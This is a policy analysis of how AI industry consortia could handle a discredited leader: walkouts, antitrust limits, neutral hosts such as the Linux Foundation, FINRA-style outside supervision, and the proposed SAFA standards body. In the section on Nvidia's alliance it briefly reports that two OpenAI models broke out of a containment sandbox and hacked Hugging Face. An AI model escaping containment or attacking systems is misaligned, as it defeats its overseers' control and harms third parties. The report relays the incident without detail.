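### Waiting for someone else to go first

Even when departures would force a leader out, each company would prefer that others leave. Suppose that in the six-member consortium a new leader would be worth $1.5 million to each company, and that giving up a seat costs a company $2 million, after counting the fee it saves. If two departures were enough to force the leader out, the six companies together would gain $9 million and lose $4 million in seats, for a net gain of $5 million. But each company that left would be $500,000 worse off, while each that stayed would be $1.5 million better off. A company that left alone would lose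 $2 million without removing the leader.

Suspension makes this problem easier to solve. If walking out temporarily costs only $500,000, a company gains $1 million by following one rival out. The first company to leave still risks being the only one.

A company that leaves also loses influence over rules it may still have to follow, and that loss is hard to value. Nash, writing about environmental codes in US trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining. Outsiders can also face the burdens. If a government adopts a consortium's safety threshold, or large customers demand it, a company that left will have to meet it without having had a say in the final draft. Hirschman saw this problem with public goods, because people can stop helping to produce them but can't escape their effects. He thought this gave people a good reason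 to stay and argue.

The companies whose departure would most damage a consortium may be the least willing to leave. Lenox reports that the firms that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or to have little chemical production, and he suspects that outsiders hardly noticed their absence. Some companies join such programmes because they would face stricter regulation or public pressure if the programme collapsed, and large AI developers probably have the most to fear from both.

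### What competition law restricts

Companies could solve the problem by agreeing to leave together, but competitors need legal advice before making such an agreement. According to the Federal Trade Commission, US law allows any company to decide on its own to stop doing business with another. An agreement among competitors to do so may be an illegal boycott, especially if together they have market power. The commission's examples include a group of trial lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants in the District of Columbia until it raised their fees. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling against them in 1990. A boycott for another purpose may also be illegal if it restricts competition and has no business justification.

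A joint walkout over a dishonest chair looks much safer than the lawyers' boycott. It does not by itself raise prices or keep a rival out of a market, and the companies could plausibly say they were protecting their reputations. The risk would grow if they used the walkout to bargain down their fees, or if they set up a replacement consortium and denied the leader's employer access to a standard it needed to compete. The companies should also avoid discussing prices or the release dates of new models when they talk about leaving.

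Consortia get no special treatment under antitrust law. The FTC warns that trade associations have no separate antitrust rules, though they can ask its staff for an opinion on a rule they propose. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published in October 2026, reports that current and former officials doubt AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting.

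The antitrust rules may become clearer, since the FTC and the Justice Department asked in February 2026 for public comments on new guidelines for collaboration among competitors. But much of the recent debate concerns agreements that are riskier than a walkout. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

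Companies can also leave one after another without agreeing to do so. The FTC gives the example of a purchasing manager who has trouble with an unreliable supplier and hears that other companies have dropped it. The manager can recommend doing the same, as long as this is not part of an agreement with competitors. By the same reasoning, a consortium member could publicly announce that it was leaving and why, and others could then decide for themselves. Each company should keep a record of its reasons.

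### Who feels the loss first

Members who prefer to stay and argue object, with good reason, that a loss of money hurts the staff and the mission before it affects the leader. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, makes a similar point about city school systems. When families leave, the workload shrinks and the most troublesome critics are gone, while senior officials are the last to lose their jobs. In the six-member consortium, an $800,000 shortfall might mean dismissing four researchers who cost $200,000 each. A chair whose salary comes from a member company would lose no pay, and neither would the head of the convening firm.

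The leader's employer could also cover the shortfall, taking a role like that of the Nigerian treasury. If two of the six companies left and the employer paid the missing $800,000 on top of its own $1 million, its share of the consortium's income would rise from about 17% to 37.5%. The departures would then make the consortium more dependent on the leader's company.

Levine adds that the number of people who leave does not show why they left or what would have kept them. Companies often drop memberships to save money or because their plans have changed, so a board can easily explain away a silent departure. It is much harder to dismiss a public letter in which the company names the conduct and says what would bring it back.

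Members could also try to protect the staff by withholding only the money the consortium has not committed. In the six-member example, each company could pay $800,000 and place the other $200,000 with a third party until an investigator reports. No researcher would lose a job, but a leader who knew the consortium could run indefinitely on the reduced fees would have little reason to give way.

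## The case for handing a consortium to a neutral host

Members vote or walk out only after a leader has damaged the consortium. Supporters of a neutral host want to limit the damage from a leader's conduct in advance by giving the consortium's name, code, money and rules to an independent foundation that no single member controls. If the head of the company that started the consortium then falls into scandal, the other members can carry on under the same name and rules without having to remove anyone or leave.

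In AI the host is often the Linux Foundation. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the foundation's role as "a neutral home where organizations that also compete can collaborate". Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, said at the launch of the Agentic AI Foundation that only open governance gives such projects the transparency and stability they need to grow, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Nalley (2026), who chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that its leaders' job is to keep important AI technologies from developing "under the proprietary control of a few companies".

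Moving to a host can also be quick. Dolan (2023), then the Linux Foundation's head of projects and legal affairs, said in a presentation that the organization could set up a new foundation within a week. The new foundation can raise money through memberships, grants and donations, and its own board decides how to spend it. An alliance that exists only as an announcement can therefore get a legal home without incorporating itself.

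These statements are about persuading rivals to work together, and none mentions misconduct. A company is more willing to put engineers on a shared project if a competitor can't later change the rules or take back the name. The same arrangement should help in a scandal, because an executive can't threaten to withdraw assets their company has already given away. The foundation can also keep paying the bills and calling meetings while the members decide what to do.

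### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia, the chip company, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. A few days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that safety filters made American closed models less useful in the defence. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and contain the intrusion, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

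Nvidia concluded that defenders need open models and tools that they can inspect and run themselves, and invited other companies to help build them. In its launch post, Nvidia also urged governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, while the Trump administration was considering limits on them. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run such models, so it had a commercial interest in what governments decided. Officials could reasonably wonder whether the alliance was giving them security advice or helping Nvidia's sales.

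The alliance had 37 founding members, including Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palantir and Hugging Face joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company did not join because of concern that people could turn open models into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers needed to take part, and that the industry needed agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. John Strand, who owns a security firm, suspected that many new AI security initiatives were trying to set standards before governments did.

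Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company, Nvidia, largely directed the alliance. He quoted Alan Shimel, the head of the publication that ran the article, who had said at the launch that the whole effort needed one neutral home. Even Zemlin's message of support called the alliance "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance".

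The alliance's first large project made the problem more pressing. On 4 August its members published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, to which companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped write it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Those records might include prompts, logs, system configurations and credentials, which few companies would want to give to a body run by a supplier or a rival. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the draft recommended independent governance so that no vendor or part of the industry would control the findings.

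### What the Linux Foundation took over

On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, the Linux Foundation announced that the alliance had moved under its governance. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) noted that this formalised a role the foundation already had as a founding partner. Nobody had forced Nvidia to make the move, and the alliance faced no public scandal at the time. It is best to hand over a consortium under those conditions, because a convening firm under attack might bargain over what it gives up.

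The alliance's website now carries the Linux Foundation's copyright notice and trademark policy, and companies join through the foundation's enrolment system. But Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, the site's main page, lists no board seats, fees, voting rules or technical committee, and no rule on conduct or on removing a leader. It invites prospective members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. The membership agreement may contain more, but the site shows only that the alliance has a neutral host, not who governs it day to day.

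The alliance's rules may resemble those of two other Linux Foundation bodies: the x402 Foundation, which supports the x402 open payments standard, and OSERA, which organises fixes for software that financial firms depend on. Their charters share so much wording that the Linux Foundation probably works from a template, though the alliance may have negotiated something different. Under the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, up to twenty Premier members pay $200,000 a year, and each appoints one representative to the governing board. Smaller companies, which pay between $25,000 and $75,000, share one representative, whom the board picks from their nominees. The Linux Foundation's *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets the price of a seat at $100,000 and gives smaller members between one and three representatives, depending on their number.

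Each representative has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. A full x402 board would have 21 representatives, with eleven needed for a quorum. Six votes could therefore pass a motion at a meeting with only eleven present, while an electronic vote without a meeting would take eleven.

Neither charter has a clause on removing a chair or board member for misconduct. The x402 board elects its chair every year, so it can replace a discredited one within twelve months. OSERA's charter sets no term for its chair and says the board may fill officer positions "at any time", but it's unclear whether this covers a position that somebody still holds. Both charters require the chair to be a voting member of the board, so a Premier member whose employee is the chair could end the chairmanship by replacing that employee on the board. Adding a removal clause would require votes from two-thirds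 of the entire board, which is 14 of 21 at x402, and approval from the Linux Foundation.

The closest thing to a conduct rule in the charters is a requirement to work professionally while maintaining "the goodwill and esteem of The Linux Foundation in the open source community". This requirement protects the host's reputation more clearly than the members', and the charters set no penalty for breaking it.

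The host's powers over money and names are much more definite. It holds all fees and has the final say over their use. It keeps 9% of the first $1 million each year and 6% of anything above that, so if twenty x402 members paid $4 million between them, it would keep $270,000. The foundation or an affiliate must own the trademarks. Under these terms, a convening firm that falls out with the other members can't take the name or freeze the bank account, which is what supporters of a neutral host want.

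The Agentic AI Foundation has a similar structure, and its governance is easier to follow than the alliance's. It has eight Platinum members. Gold members, the next tier down, pay $200,000 each and can elect a shared representative to the board, who in January 2026 was Zhong Wu of Shopify. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size, and can nominate people to committees. A technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member reviews proposals for new projects, and anyone can watch its fortnightly meetings.

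| Body | Yearly price of a guaranteed board seat | Seats for members who pay less | How the chair is chosen | Rule on removing the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not on its site | Not on its site | Not on its site | Not on its site |
| Agentic AI Foundation | $350,000 | A shared seat that Gold members elect | Platinum members can nominate officers | None in its membership terms |
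| x402 Foundation | $200,000 | One, filled by the board | Yearly board vote | None beyond the yearly vote |
| OSERA | $100,000 | One to three, filled by the board | Board vote, no fixed term | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation also offers some evidence that a neutral home helps rivals cooperate. Its projects include the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to tools and data. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released an extension to the protocol that they had developed together. Nalley, who chairs the board, attributed this cooperation to the protocol's move to neutral governance. He would be expected to say so, and both companies had their own reasons to want a common standard. But OpenAI might well have hesitated to build on a standard that Anthropic could change at will.

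The alliance has not had the same success with the companies that stayed away. Nvidia's list of "inaugural partners" eventually grew from 37 names to 122, including Amazon, Intel and Mistral, but it still lacked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's absence is unsurprising, since Amodei's stated objection was to open models, not to who ran the alliance.

### November 2026 as a test

About ten weeks after the move, on 12 November, [chief executive] of [convening firm] resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman suspected of being a Chinese intelligence operative. He admitted infidelity, and the board reinstated him on 23 November [verified source]. The board said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk, and its independent investigation continues with his cooperation [verified source].

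There are no known reports of a member leaving the alliance over this, or of a public statement about it from the alliance or the Linux Foundation. Supporters of a neutral host would have predicted that outcome, but so would almost everyone else, so it does little to support their case.

Huang was gone for only eleven days, less time than many large companies would take to decide whether to leave an alliance. He was involved in the alliance as head of the firm that started it, and the allegations did not concern the alliance's work. Many members also buy Nvidia's chips or build products around them, which gave them a reason to keep quiet whoever hosted the alliance. If they had paid fees on the x402 terms, leaving would have saved them nothing in the short run, because those terms rule out refunds. A company that joined in September 2026 would have paid until September 2027.

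Some members may have reacted unnoticed. The alliance got little press coverage after early September, so a small company could have left without being reported, and a large one could have moved its engineers to other work while leaving its logo on the alliance's site. Comparing code contributions and meeting attendance before and after 12 November would be more informative than the lack of headlines.

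SAFE was still a proposal at the time of the handover. The host might have mattered more if SAFE had already been collecting incident reports, because members would then have had good reason to ask whether anyone at Nvidia could read them. The Linux Foundation could have given a more reassuring answer than Nvidia.

A fairer test would compare the alliance with a similar body that Nvidia had kept under its own control. The closest match is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026 to develop advanced open models, with support from Mistral, Perplexity and Cursor. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* describes the coalition as an Nvidia scheme and mentions no transfer to a foundation, so it appears to have stayed under Nvidia. Mistral and Perplexity are also listed as alliance partners. If they had left the coalition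 in November but stayed in the alliance, the neutral host would have been a plausible explanation. Neither is known to have left either body, so the comparison doesn't favour either arrangement.

In the same week, at the KubeCon conference in Salt Lake City, Nvidia also donated OpenShell, open-source software for running AI agents securely, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source organisation OpenUK, told ITPro that Huang's exit had overshadowed what should have been big news. The scandal did not stop the donation, however, and the companies and developers who use OpenShell will now govern it, regardless of who runs Nvidia.

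OpenShell is also a better example of the neutral-host model than the alliance, because Nvidia gave away working software. The alliance's handover covered its name and governance, but much of the technology that Nvidia listed at the launch belongs to other organizations. For example, Microsoft's contribution is its own bug-finding system, and Hugging Face had offered its safe file format for models to the PyTorch Foundation. Most of these tools would survive if the alliance collapsed, but the Linux Foundation's ownership of the alliance's name would do little to protect them.

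### Sponsors' seats and Nvidia's engineers

Critics of neutral hosts say, with some justification, that large sponsors buy control of the board. At the listed price, the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members together pay $2.8 million a year for their board seats, and they also fill the whole technical committee. At x402 and OSERA, the board even chooses the smaller members' representatives. A start-up that objected to the chair's conduct would have to persuade one of the large companies to raise the matter.

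Defenders can reply that the aim is to stop any one company from dominating, and that the rules mostly achieve this. At x402, a company and its affiliates can have only one representative. On a board of nine with one vote each, the leader's employer would need four other companies on its side to defeat a motion for removal that takes a simple majority. The Coalition for Secure AI, which OASIS hosts, also gives each organisation one vote, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. Equal votes among large sponsors are a safeguard when one company is protecting its own executive. They help much less if the sponsors all want to protect the same person, or if smaller members are the ones complaining.

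A neutral host doesn't guarantee equal votes either. Meta held a majority of the votes in the PyTorch Foundation for a year, even though the foundation was already part of the Linux Foundation. Members should therefore read the voting clause before relying on the host's reputation.

The other common complaint is that the convening firm still does most of the consortium's work. Nvidia supplies the alliance with models, model weights, data and research on agent software, including NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit. A foundation that owned the name and chaired the meetings still couldn't train a replacement for Nvidia's models. Brock made a related point about OpenShell's future, saying that open source needs continued funding from Nvidia and the other companies that benefit from it.

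Open licences partly answer critics' concern about the alliance's dependence on Nvidia. If Nvidia lost interest in NOOA, other members could keep developing the code it had already released. Other companies also contribute, such as HPE, which works on a system for verifying the identity of AI agents. A few engineers at another company can maintain software, but advanced models become outdated quickly and cost a great deal to replace, so the critics seem to be right about models. The alliance could reduce its dependence by requiring every important project to have maintainers from at least two companies, so that somebody outside Nvidia already knows the code when a crisis comes.

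### Oversight of the host

Handing a consortium to a foundation also means trusting the people who run the foundation. The Linux Foundation already hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the alliance. Serious misconduct by Linux Foundation executives would embarrass all of them, and their boards could only complain. By contrast, a scandal at a convening firm mostly affects the bodies that firm started.

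A neutral host that depends on membership fees might hesitate to tell a major sponsor that its representative must step down. Members of x402 and OSERA, for example, must also join the Linux Foundation, whose top membership tier costs $500,000 a year. But the foundation has many sponsors, so losing one would hurt it less than it would hurt a six-member consortium. It also has a strong interest in appearing fair, because companies would stop bringing it their projects if they thought it took sides.

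The Linux Foundation does take sides on policy. In the week before the alliance's launch, it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in an open letter supporting open models, and it has urged policymakers to treat such models as defensive assets. It can be neutral between Nvidia and Cisco while opposing the restrictions that some AI developers want, so a company that disagrees with the alliance's politics has no more reason to join now than it had in July.

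Members can protect themselves by agreeing in advance how they would leave the host. A charter could let two-thirds of the board transfer the consortium's name and unspent money to another nonprofit if they lost confidence in the host. The x402 and OSERA charters contain no such provision. Under those charters, a board that left the Linux Foundation could take a copy of any open-source code but would need the foundation's consent to keep the name and the money.

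## The case for an outside supervisor with power over leaders

A neutral host can keep a consortium's accounts open during a scandal, but the x402 and OSERA charters leave the board to judge its own leader. Supporters of outside supervision doubt that rivals and business partners will judge a leader well, even under a well-drafted charter. They think a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members) needs an outside supervisor who can act against its leader.

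The case for an outside supervisor is strongest when a consortium has power over companies. If the consortium only writes guidance, a dishonest chair mostly damages the members' credibility. If it decides whether a model has passed a safety test, the chair could be lenient with one company or delay a rival's product, and the harmed company would have to complain to the board that the chair leads. With an outside supervisor, the company could take its complaint there instead. The supervisor would also be responsible for investigating, so no director would have to start a case against a colleague.

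US securities regulation has the best-developed system of this kind, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have looked to it as a model for AI.

### FINRA and the commission above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces conduct rules for US stockbrokers. It dates from 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. FINRA inspects brokerages, fines them and can expel them. Most of its money comes from fees the firms pay. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm can't put much pressure on FINRA by threatening to leave, whether it is criticizing FINRA's leaders or employs one of them.

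FINRA's rules require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. A full board has 22 members: eleven from the public, ten from the industry and the chief executive. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-sized firms one and large firms three, so the largest brokerages can't take all the industry seats. If the board voted by simple majority on dismissing the chief executive, and the chief executive stood aside, the public governors would hold eleven of the remaining 21 votes, enough to decide the matter without industry support.

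The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, supervises FINRA. The SEC's powers over self-regulatory organisations come from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (govinfo, *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*). FINRA must register with the SEC and file every proposed rule change with it. Most changes need the SEC's approval, although a few kinds, such as new fees, take effect on filing.

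Section 19(h)(4) lets the SEC censure or remove an officer or director of a self-regulatory organisation. The SEC must first give notice and offer a hearing, and it must base its findings on the record of the case. It has to find that the person did at least one of these things:

- wilfully broke the Act, the SEC's rules or the organisation's own rules
- wilfully abused their authority
- failed, without reasonable justification or excuse, to make members follow the rules

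The SEC must also conclude that acting is necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors, or to serve the Act's other purposes. Failure to enforce the rules is a valuable ground for removal because it covers a leader who breaks no rule personally but ignores violations by a friend's company. None of the consortium removal clauses discussed earlier explicitly includes this ground.

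Until 2010 the provision applied to "any officer or director", so a leader who expected charges had a reason to resign and then argue that the SEC had lost its power over them. Congress then extended the provision to anyone who held office at the time of the alleged misconduct. The SEC can't remove someone who has already left, but it can still censure them.

Other parts of section 19 let the SEC suspend the organisation's registration for up to a year, revoke it, or restrict what the organisation does. The SEC can also expel a member firm that wilfully breaks securities law. If it can prove a wilful violation, it can bar an individual, including the head of a brokerage, from working for any member. The power to bar individuals would fill a gap in AI consortia, whose members can't dismiss the head of a convening firm.

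The SEC also protects firms from one another. It can cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or that burdens competition unnecessarily, and it can order an organisation to admit a firm that it wrongly turned away. In November 2024, a federal appeals court made this review more important when it held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body needs government supervision when it uses that kind of government power.

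However, the SEC can remove a leader only on narrow grounds. It probably could not remove a chair who embarrassed the organisation through a legal but unpopular decision or something in their private life. Members who wanted to remove such a chair would still need their own removal clause.

### Richard Grasso and the New York Stock Exchange

The main precedent for outside pressure on the head of a self-regulatory organisation is the fall of Richard Grasso, chairman and chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange was a nonprofit that ran a market and policed the brokers who traded on it. Its 27-seat board included heads of firms that the exchange regulated. Those directors had a say in Grasso's pay while he ran the organisation that could discipline their firms.

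On 27 August 2003 the exchange announced that it had extended Grasso's contract and would pay him $139.5 million in deferred pay and retirement benefits. Within a week SEC chairman William Donaldson wrote to the exchange demanding to know how the board had set his pay. In its reply on 9 September, the exchange revealed that Grasso was due another $48 million, which he agreed to give up.

The criticism continued. In mid-September, officials who oversaw large public pension funds in California and New York called on Grasso to resign. The funds had no votes on the exchange's board, but they invested enormous sums through its member firms and could speak for millions of savers. On 17 September Grasso offered to resign if the directors wanted him to. They voted 13 to 7 by telephone to ask for his resignation, and he resigned.

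Thirteen votes fell short of a majority of the board's 27 seats. This did not matter because the directors were asking for a resignation that Grasso had already offered. If he had refused, and the rules had required a majority of all seats to remove him, thirteen votes would not have been enough.

The SEC never used its removal power against Grasso. It would have struggled to show that he had wilfully broken a rule or abused his authority, because his own board had approved the pay. But the directors knew that Donaldson's agency approved the exchange's rules and could restrict its operations, so they could not ignore his letter as they might have ignored one from a newspaper or an unhappy member. The pension funds and the press applied similar pressure within the same three weeks, so it's impossible to separate the letter's effect from theirs.

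The later attempt to recover the money failed. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, sued in May 2004, alleging that the pay was unreasonable under the state's nonprofit law. Grasso denied wrongdoing and said the board had approved it. In October 2006 a trial judge ordered him to return a large part of the money. In June 2008 New York's highest court threw out four of the claims because the attorney general had no authority to bring them. A lower appeals court dismissed the rest a few days later, partly because the exchange had since become a for-profit company, and the state did not appeal.

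The changes to the board lasted longer. John Reed, a former co-head of Citigroup, took over as interim chairman for a salary of one dollar. In November 2003 the members approved a much smaller board whose directors had to be independent of the brokers the exchange regulated, and the SEC approved the plan in December. The exchange moved the industry's representatives to a separate advisory board and split the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Its head of regulation now reported to the independent directors, so the chief executive no longer controlled the oversight of firms whose business the exchange wanted.

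This part of the precedent may be more useful to an AI consortium than Grasso's resignation. Replacing him without changing anything else would have left the regulated firms setting the next chairman's pay.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for the most capable AI models. He wanted it to be modelled on FINRA rather than set up as a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on such a regulator, and that early design choices would decide whether it worked.

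The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李's summary of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The effort reportedly stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

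Accounts differ on whether the resulting body exists yet, so the companies' own statements are the best guide. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. That statement describes a plan, and none of the three companies is known to have announced a launch by early December.

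Most of the detail comes from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies hoped to start the group by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors of models and laboratories. It would also turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific practices.

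The reported candidates to lead it are well connected. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* named two people whom the working group had considered for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on the shortlist for chair. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan, but 李 cautioned that some people on the list had not yet been contacted and that some might no longer be under consideration.

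A respected chair would help SAFA's reputation but would not settle who could dismiss that chair. The companies have not said publicly how SAFA would choose its board, how many seats would go to people from outside the industry, or who would pay for it. The membership rules were also undecided in September. If the founders appoint the directors and fund SAFA, it could have much the same structure as the Frontier Model Forum, but with power over the release of models.

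FINRA's board can dismiss its chief executive, as many boards can. Unusually, the SEC can step in if the board refuses, and firms can't escape by resigning. SAFA would lack both of these protections against bad leaders unless Congress or an agency supplied them. Stan reported that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, and some of their representatives apparently still hope for it later, so the gap may be temporary. But once a founding board had got used to working without a supervisor, it would have little reason to invite one in.

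The gap could also hurt competitors. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, according to 李. A brokerage that FINRA treats unfairly can go to the SEC, but an AI company with a complaint about SAFA would have to persuade SAFA's founders or sue, probably under antitrust law.

AI companies have been more willing to support principles than supervision. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a Buckingham Palace reception for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. But they were not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

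### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A case in Britain shows how quickly outside scrutiny can work, even when the scrutinisers have no vote. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds high-risk science, including AI research. Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's AI action plan, had chaired it since 2022. In July 2026 he told officials that he intended to take a job at Anthropic, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

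The government had full legal power to stop him. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, the Secretary of State appoints ARIA's chair and can remove the chair for long absence, for unfitness, or on any other grounds the minister thinks appropriate. The minister can remove ARIA's chief executive and other executive members only in the interests of national security.

Officials chose to manage the conflict of interest instead. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament in a letter that they had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he could not use information from ARIA to help the company. Anthropic held that his job, which involved dealing with governments, would not conflict with his work at the agency (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair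 to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. She said she would publish the letter and the reply.

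Clifford decided on 6 September to step down and announced it the next day. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to the Guardian, senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the known facts fitted both versions. Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained.

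At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. The safeguards for those two months included a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. A consortium could copy this arrangement when a leader with a conflict of interest has agreed to leave but members need time to find a replacement.

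Nobody had accused Clifford of abusing his position, and he may have had private reasons to leave. Still, the timing suggests that scrutiny mattered, since within days he gave up an arrangement that officials had spent August approving. The supervisor with the power to remove him had already cleared the dual role. A committee without that power objected publicly, and ministers had to answer it. On the day of the announcement, a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) how much thought the department had given to how the conflict would look to Parliament and the public.

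A private consortium would face less of this pressure. ARIA spends public money, and a minister has to explain to Parliament why its chair is still in the job. Legislators can call the chair of an industry body to a hearing, but no minister has to answer for keeping that person on.

| Body | Outsider who can remove its head | Grounds | Hearing first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA or a US stock exchange | The SEC | Wilful violation, wilful abuse of authority, or unexcused failure to enforce the rules | Yes |
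| ARIA (its chair) | The Secretary of State | Absence, unfitness, or anything else the minister considers appropriate | The Act does not mention one |
| SAFA, as reported | Nobody | None | No |

### Political interference

Companies have good reason to fear a supervisor that answers to politicians. A minister with ARIA-style powers could remove the chair of a safety body for publishing an inconvenient finding. The SEC can remove leaders only on narrower grounds, and they can appeal to a federal court. An AI supervisor should similarly have to prove misconduct under existing rules, publish its reasons and face review by a judge.

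Those limits would not stop a supervisor from ignoring misconduct by a leader the government likes. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct, so members of a similar AI commission might hesitate to investigate one of his allies. He also publicly supported Huang, an AI executive, on 4 December 2026 after a difficult hearing in Congress, according to The National. If the supervisor failed to act, consortium members would have no order to challenge in court, as a wrongly removed leader would.

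Governments can influence an organisation's leadership without formal power to remove its leaders, as the UK government did by putting pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Refusing to create a supervisor therefore wouldn't keep politics out of leadership decisions. A statute with clear grounds for removal might at least make the pressure easier to see.

### Slow procedure

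Formal supervision is slow. Section 19(h)(4) sets no deadline for a decision about a leader and does not provide for suspending the person in the meantime. If a self-regulatory organisation wanted to improve its removal clause and the SEC had doubts, approval could take up to 240 days from when the SEC published the proposal. New York's case over Grasso's pay took four years and recovered nothing.

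By contrast, Grasso resigned three weeks after the announcement about his pay, and Clifford decided to leave four days after his new job became public. Neither was formally removed. A supervisor can evidently get a leader to leave quickly just by asking questions, but only if the leader or board cares about the answers. If a leader refused to resign, members would have to use the slow removal procedure.

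The consortium's board and the supervisor could reduce delay by dividing the work. The board would suspend a leader within days, under a clause like those discussed earlier, and the supervisor would then have perhaps ninety days to decide on removal. If the board refused to suspend the leader, the supervisor could do so itself for a short period.

### Capture of the supervisor

A supervisor can also become too close to the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. The risk is high in AI because few people outside the large developers understand the most advanced models, and those who do can move between government and industry. Paul Christiano, one of SAFA's possible scientific advisers, advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing office, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. These overlapping roles show how few people there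 are to choose from, though they are not evidence that he is biased.

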